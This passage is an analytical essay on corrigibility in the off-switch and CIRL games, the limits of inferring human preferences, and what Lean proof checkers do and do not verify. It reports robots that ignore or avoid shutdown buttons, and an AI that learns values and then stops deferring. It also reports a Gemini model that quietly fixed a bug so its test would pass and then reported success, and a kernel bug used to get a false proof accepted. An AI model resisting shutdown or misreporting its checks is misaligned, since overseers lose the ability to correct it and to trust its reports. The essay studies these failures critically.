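The off-switch paper uses separate symbols for the distribution that U comes from and the robot's belief about U, and assumes "for now" that the two are equal. A critic can therefore drop this assumption and keep the rest of the model. Carey (2017) did something similar in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.

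In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign in the robot's copy of the formula to a plus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky plan is worth 2 or 54, so it chooses that plan whatever the human says. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, the result is −50. These results contribute −2.5 to the average, and every other outcome is worth at most 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

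Adding a shutdown button does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty robot believes the human gives the right order more than 99% of the time, but none of its hypotheses makes stopping the better choice. It therefore treats an order to stop as one of the human's rare mistakes. The same thing happens in the original game if the robot is certain that U is positive, because deferring is then worth (1 − e) × U, which is less than U for any error rate e above zero.

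If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, which raises the average to 0.9. But a faulty robot will still avoid the button if it can find a way to. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, even a working robot shut down and achieved nothing. With a reward that exactly replaced what the robot expected to lose, it avoided the button whenever doing so brought even a small benefit. Carey recommended a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system had errors.

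*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether it is desirable for a robot to ignore an irrational human, with Milli and colleagues on one side and Carey on the other. The two results are compatible. In both, the robot overrides the human when it trusts its own judgement more, and whether that is good depends on whether its judgement is in fact better.

A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* summed up Carey's criticism as "where there's a proof there's also an assumption". The commenter considered it a real problem but pointed out that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that people had not given up on the framework. This defence is fair for most methods but weaker for an off switch, because people need one most when they have implemented something else wrongly.

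### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, is about the list of options. The robot could also refuse to let anyone switch it off, study the human until it has learned all it can, and then decide for itself. The table gives the value of each choice in the first example, assuming that the robot can learn U perfectly and at no cost:

| | Human never errs | Human errs 20% of the time | Human errs 50% of the time |
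|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defer | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Stay on, learn U, then decide | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The new option is better than deferring to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had seen this possibility. They named an important limitation of their model: the robot can learn about its objective only from the human's use of the switch. If it had other sources, they wrote, the robot might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide.

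The human benefits if the robot learns the truth, but the danger is that it learns something false. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to listen to people until it learns that the colour is red. It then has no reason to keep listening, because it never considered that people might not want paperclips. An AI that expects to learn the colour later also has a reason to protect itself now.

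In an exchange reported in the same essay, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, replied to Yudkowsky that the example requires a prior that gives zero probability to everything except coloured paperclips. An AI with a broader prior would act cautiously and ask permission while it was unsure. Russell saw no problem with an AI keeping watch if that were certain to be harmless, and otherwise it would ask first. He also defended learning values instead of writing them down, with the analogy that someone who cannot work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still make progress by writing an algorithm and proving it correct.

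Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he said that an AI stops investigating when more evidence is not worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that any rule people can now state would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI people would never need to switch off, but if the programmers got one line wrong, the AI would not let them fix it.

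According to the essay, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. This seems right, and neither side found an error in the other's mathematics. Russell also argued that if the prior excludes people's true preferences but includes a version that is 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value. This holds if "0.1% different" means that maximizing the wrong version loses 0.1% of the value. It may not hold if the phrase means that the two versions disagree about one ordinary choice in a thousand, because a powerful optimizer could pick an extreme outcome on which they differ completely.

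A later defender of the approach argued that the problem comes from the bad prior, not from updating. If the AI's hypotheses include the human's true preferences, and the AI correctly concludes that staying on would serve those preferences better, then switching it off would be a mistake. Someone replied that many researchers want a corrigible AI because they do not expect to get the prior right.

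*Human Control* (2023) reported that nobody had yet found an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept corrections across plausible toy examples. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirmed that when the human is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes deference and a working off switch part of the AI's utility function, so that they do not depend on its uncertainty about people. It also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an AI that always accepts correction may still do more harm than good.

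### One behaviour, many preferences

How much people's behaviour reveals about them determines whether an AI could be wrong about them in a way that no evidence would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair (p, R) fits a person with policy π when p(R) = π.

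In their example, Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he bets as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and both explain the call.

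Some planner connects any reward function to any behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it means that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. These pairs all fit a person equally well:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour anyway.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, like Shah's twitching robot.
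- The person is perfectly anti-rational and hates exactly what they do.
- For any sensible account of the person, there is a mirror image in which they want the opposite and are wrong in the opposite way.

The mirror image gives the same policy because two minus signs cancel. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. In the off-switch game, a person who presses the switch may be rational and dislike the action, or anti-rational and like it. The error rate is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The robot cannot tell from the presses which case it is in unless it has some other way to find out U.

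The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to solve this problem. Suppose that the shortest program for a person's behaviour takes a million bits. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than a million bits. The first three pairs in the list add only a few instructions to that program, so they are almost as short as possible. A mirror image is about as long as the original pair, because it adds only the two minus signs.

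Two descriptions that are "about as long" as each other can still have very different prior probabilities, as they did for AIXI. If the minus signs add 20 bits, a prior like AIXI's favours the original over its mirror image by about a million to one. Odds of only two to one would settle the choice between those two for an AI that maximizes expected reward, because two-thirds of R minus one-third of R is still a positive multiple of R. But the odds would come from the choice of programming language, not from anything the person did, and further observation couldn't change them because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

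Armstrong and Mindermann argued informally that the sensible account is longer than the first three pairs, but they labelled this a conjecture and did not prove it. A sensible account has to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. The conjecture could be false if the shortest program for human behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function. Even then, the sensible account would be at most slightly shorter than the first three pairs, because the proved part of the result puts those pairs close to the minimum length.

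The theorem still allows an observer to learn what people want, but only with some assumption that the behaviour itself does not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions. Some of these may be simple. For example, assuming that people do better by their own preferences than they would by choosing at random rules out the mirror image of anyone reasonably competent, although it does not rule out the person who wants to do exactly what they do. An observer could also look inside the decision procedure. If Alice were a program, the observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided that the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean.

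### What an assumed planner reveals

Later researchers mostly assume a planner and study how much of the reward function can then be recovered. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked this out for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. Even with infinite data, several reward functions often fit equally well.

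*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact ambiguity for one common planner, which chooses better actions more often but not always. Behaviour then determines the reward function only up to changes of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, β is now the discount rate and Φ gives any number to each state. This is like a hotel that pays guests ten dollars when they arrive and takes ten back when they leave, which gives nobody a reason to change their plans. Such ambiguity is much less serious than the mirror image, because all the remaining reward functions recommend the same behaviour. They may stop agreeing if the environment changes, for instance if guests find a way to leave without returning the money.

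If the assumed planner is wrong, the method still recovers a well-defined reward function, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that it need not be the agent's own. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality caused far more error than the irrationality itself. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, and so chose a nearby reward over a better one further away. An observer who assumed that this person could see everything would conclude that the distant reward was not much better.

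Some planners tolerate mistakes better than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that the assumption of perfect rationality tolerates none, while the assumption of noisy rationality tolerates many kinds. None of the standard planners tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of how the environment works. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) showed that small errors in the model of the person can be catastrophic in general. But under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model of the person leads to better estimates of what people want.

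Researchers have also tried to learn the reward function and the degree of rationality together. This is difficult because doubling a person's rewards while halving their sensitivity to those rewards leaves their behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) removes this ambiguity by fixing the scale of the reward, and gives exact conditions for recovering both quantities in competitive games, such as that the players must not choose purely at random. But the method assumes that players are noisily rational, which rules out anti-rational players.

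*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns from several experts and allows for some who consistently prefer the worse option. The probability that an expert prefers option i to option j depends on α × (R(i) − R(j)), where α measures how far to trust that expert and may be negative. An expert with α = 1 who sees a difference of 2 and an expert with α = −1 who sees a difference of −2 both prefer option i 88% of the time. Comparing experts can show who disagrees with whom, but if two experts agree and a third contradicts them, the third may be the only honest one. Identifying the honest experts therefore requires a further assumption, such as that most of them are trustworthy.

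People's beliefs create a similar problem, because a person who buys lottery tickets may enjoy gambling or may overestimate the chance of winning. The usual solution is to assume that people's expectations are correct on average. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reviews methods from economics and machine learning, treats this as a strong assumption. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour as the exact one, but it still needs some of the players to be approximately optimal.

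All of these methods assume that there is a reward function to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one. This difference matters in the off-switch game if the robot proposes a trade between the egg and the album from Thornley's example. If the owner has a preferential gap between them, no single number U describes the trade. The owner can still press the switch or leave it alone, but the robot would be wrong to infer from that choice that the trade was good or bad.

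## What readers, language models and proof checkers catch in formal text

In the cases so far, someone eventually noticed what the formal part of an argument had left out, but many earlier readers had missed it. Two studies from 2012 suggest how equations affect readers, and the large volume of AI-written mathematics in 2026 has shown what a proof checker adds.

### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and came to suspect that people in his new field were too impressed by equations. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he tested this on 200 American adults with a master's degree or a doctorate, recruited online and paid 50 cents each for about five minutes' work.

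Each participant read two abstracts from well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson picked one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence that introduced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

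The table gives the rating of the abstract with the equation minus the rating of the one without it. The 95% ranges follow from the averages and standard deviations that Eriksson reports.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
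| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The average effect is small compared with the differences between individual raters, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. The most experienced readers, who had read over 100 research reports, were no less impressed by the equation than people who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspected that training in mathematics protects people from this effect, but he pointed out that people with science degrees may differ from the other raters in more than their mathematical training.

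The design also lacked a version of the abstracts with an extra sentence but no symbols, so the raters may have been impressed by hearing that the researchers had built a model rather than by the equation itself. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, found a related weakness in three studies with 3,193 participants. People were tempted to calculate when a problem contained numbers, even when the right answer needed no mathematics. These studies aren't a replication, since their participants weren't judging research.

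Many people who read about AI risk on forums probably have technical training, and in Eriksson's data that group did not rate work higher for including the equation. But his equation was nonsense, and most of the equations in the AI cases are correct. A trained reader who checks the chain rule in Carlsmith's estimate, or the permutations in the power-seeking theorems, will find that they work, and may then trust the conclusion more than they should. This is closer to another habit that Eriksson complained about but did not test, mistaking properties of a mathematical model for properties of the real world.

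### Equations that put readers off

Equations can also deter readers. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted the equations set on their own lines in all 649 papers that three leading ecology and evolution journals published in 1998, and looked up how often other researchers had cited each paper by 2011.

Each additional equation per page of main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. The reduction compounds, so two additional equations per page would leave about half the citations (0.72² = 0.52). Most of the drop came from citing papers that had no theoretical model of their own, which gave 35% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Theoretical papers cited equation-heavy work about as often as other work.

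Fawcett and Higginson suggest putting more explanation between the equations, or moving some equations to an appendix, where they found no effect on citations. The evidence about appendices is weak, because its 95% range runs from a loss of 35% to a gain of 52% per equation, which includes a loss as large as the one for the main text. Fawcett and Higginson also warn that moving equations out of the main text may obscure the model's assumptions, and advise authors to state those assumptions explicitly in the main text.

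Papers with many equations may differ from others in topic and difficulty, so the study doesn't show that deleting equations would bring an author more citations. Gibbons (2012) addressed this causal question in a reply, though he too wanted more accessible theory and better mathematical education for biologists. Chitnis and Smith (2012) replied that readers should also make an effort to understand the theory.

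The two findings are compatible, since someone can be impressed by a paper's equations without working through them. Neither study tested whether readers could find a mistake. But if forum readers skip equations as biologists seem to, they read only the title and the prose, where words like "contained" and "most" change their meaning.

### What a proof checker checks

A proof checker doesn't skip anything. The best known, Lean, dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

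Lean treats a theorem's statement and its proof as separate pieces of code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, but the statement only has to make grammatical sense and can be false. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a short version that looks right but covers all of Lean's natural numbers, including 0. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but will reject every attempt to prove it.

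That mistake does little harm because it makes the theorem impossible to prove. A mistake in the other direction makes a theorem easier, and then nothing goes wrong when the kernel checks it. Here is a complete example:

```
def safe (plan : String) : Prop := plan = plan

theorem every_plan_is_safe (plan : String) : safe plan := Eq.refl plan
```

The first line defines a plan as safe if it is identical to itself. The second states that every plan is safe and proves it correctly. `safe` is only a label in Lean, so if we replaced it with `dangerous` in both lines, the same proof would establish that every plan is dangerous.

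In a file this short, anyone can see the trick. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses an equally short definition in his talks, where a number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. Anyone who remembers school mathematics can check whether this matches what they mean by "odd". A definition of "safe" is much harder to check, as with the paper whose definition covered accurate instructions for making nerve gas.

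Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny files that all compile. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. Automated checks can expose three of the six tricks, for example by listing the axioms a proof relies on. The other three change a definition or a type and pass every check, including one by a separate kernel, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice them.

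*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis kept the ordinary definitions of primes and arithmetic but replaced the equation with a subtraction whose result must be 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, as in 3 + 3 − 20. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the altered statement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic and found that 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6.

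All six kernels were right, because the proof does establish the statement in the file. More kernels would not have helped.

### 722 papers and a sign error

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it would add more formalizations as it obtained them.

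OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. This was a derivation error, meaning that a line did not follow from the lines before it. Lean is very good at catching such errors, but none of the three papers had Lean code.

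Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or about 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and the corollary is itself impressive. But someone told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" will probably assume that Lean has checked the conjecture.

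Comparing a theorem with its Lean statement can be a lot of work. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains definitions that human experts have checked, and a statement that uses only those is usually easy to read. Other statements need new definitions. Stating one version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalized in October, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. In November, the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

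According to the post, Axiom's proof itself is the strongest evidence that those definitions are right. This makes sense because the classification says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a typo had changed one of the sporadic groups, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. A proof that every plan is safe would not give the same evidence for its definition of "safe", because a looser definition only makes the theorem easier to prove.

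Xena recommends three more tests. Somebody has to compile the code, which took a 96-core machine for Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof must use only the expected axioms, since an author could otherwise add the conclusion as an axiom. A second kernel should also accept the proof.

*The Footprint Moved* describes how Artificial Wasteland, a small website, applied all four tests to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages had claimed more than the files proved. Two files also failed to compile under the newest version of Lean. This is one site's audit of itself, but it fits the pattern of OpenAI's release, in which the proofs were fine but the prose around them overstated what they proved.

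### When a language model does the translating

Until recently, only specialists could formalize a research paper. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. This makes errors in derivations much easier to catch, but also means that a language model often writes the statement as well as the proof.

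Dougherty and von Hippel (2026), in *Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs*, a LessWrong post from January, warn against assuming that anything formal must be sound. They gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asked it to write a test for the program. Gemini wrote the test, but it also rewrote the program without the bug, ran the test on the new version and reported that it had passed. A model asked to verify complicated software can make the same kind of substitution by proving a simplified version correct, which misses bugs in the parts it left out. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, shared the post with a mailing list of safety engineers and called this kind of substitution particularly insidious.

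The post also describes a computer scientist who was convinced he had solved a major problem because Lean accepted most of his proof and marked only a few errors. In ordinary programming, a few remaining errors usually mean the work is nearly done, but in a proof they may mean the theorem is false. A programmer can often fix a bug by slightly changing what the program does, whereas changing a theorem to rescue its proof means proving something else. The computer scientist had bet on his proof, and the deadline for settling the bets passed before he finished it.

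One commenter on the post writes the main theorem statements with as little help from AI as possible, so that any mistakes in them should be random and unlikely to make a proof easy. Dougherty and von Hippel agree, and are working on tools that help people specify what they want a program to do and check that they have specified it correctly.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, study mismatches between proofs in prose and their Lean versions. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem stated in its code, but it does not check the written argument.

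They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As in the containment argument, this limit applies to methods that must work in every case, and it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one Lean statement with one theorem.

### Fooling the checker

A proof checker is a program, and it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, we always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language.

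The disproof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

Nanoda had no such gap, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed about a week earlier. Kumar's proof passed the older version because the old nanoda accepted the part that Lean failed to check. Two checkers' errors are not independent when a person or an AI model has adjusted a proof until both accept it.

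Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares a second checker to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere but that won't start when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura still considers independent checking worthwhile, because it took two separate bugs to fool both programs, but he tells users to keep both up to date. That advice seems right, because the repaired nanoda should have rejected the proof.

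Language models are very good at finding bugs of this kind, and they have also helped to remove them. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, introduces con-leche, a checker that Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if the usual set theory is consistent. Compiler bugs could still cause errors, so Lean also comes with a version of the checker in a second programming language.

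When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used the new checker, con-leche, to verify it. Breitner, the engineer who supervised Claude's work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

The risk that a false proof gets past several current checkers is therefore small and shrinking. None of this work affects the two-line proof that every plan is safe, which con-leche would also accept.

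### Alignment arguments in a proof checker

A forum user once proposed putting the main argument for each approach to alignment into a proof assistant. This would produce a table with the approaches as rows and the assumptions they need as columns, and researchers could make progress by replacing broad assumptions with better-supported ones. Someone replied that formal methods do not check whether assumptions are right. Another point raised in the discussion was that machine-written formal code is almost useless to anyone who doesn't read it.

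The proposal would work well for some of the gaps in the earlier cases. For the counting argument for scheming, somebody could use Lean to define a set of scheming goals and a set of other goals and prove that the first set is larger. But they could not prove that training will probably produce a schemer until they added a premise connecting the size of a set with its probability, such as that training is equally likely to pick each goal. This premise would then be part of the theorem, where any critic could see it. The completeness assumption would have come to light in the same way, because without it the claim that every agent that avoids dominated strategies maximizes expected utility is false, and nobody could have finished a proof of it.

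A proof checker would not have found the gap in the argument built on the power-seeking theorems, because the theorems' proofs are correct. Lean would accept them whether the robot has one "off" state or nine. The doubtful premise is a claim about the world, that the count tells us something about the goals of real AI systems, and the theorems don't depend on it.

Proving something about an actual trained network is harder still. The paper *Compact Proofs* covered only toy versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a LessWrong post, notes that the paper's proofs were numerical calculations and did not use Lean. The computation they required grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width meant nearly eight times as much computation. The post calls applying formal methods to the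 trained network itself a nonstarter.

Other researchers want to prove things about the software and machines around an AI, and must decide how much of the world to describe. Dougherty and von Hippel give the example of a nuclear reactor controller. A proof about the code alone does little to show whether the reactor will overheat. A proof that covers the reactor needs a description of how its temperature changes, which makes the theorem's statement much longer. People then have to review that statement, which may be as hard as reviewing the code. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the proof checker check the answer and a human check the question, and suspects that people may never be able to hand over checking the question.

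Two people in the field have a bet, at odds of up to ten to one, on whether anyone can make a provably unpickable lock. One version of the theorem would be that, for every sequence of movements in a simulation of the lock, if the lock opens, the movements were those of the right key. Lean could check a proof of this even if the proof were millions of lines long. But if the simulation contains only keys and picks, the theorem doesn't cover a burglar with a drill.
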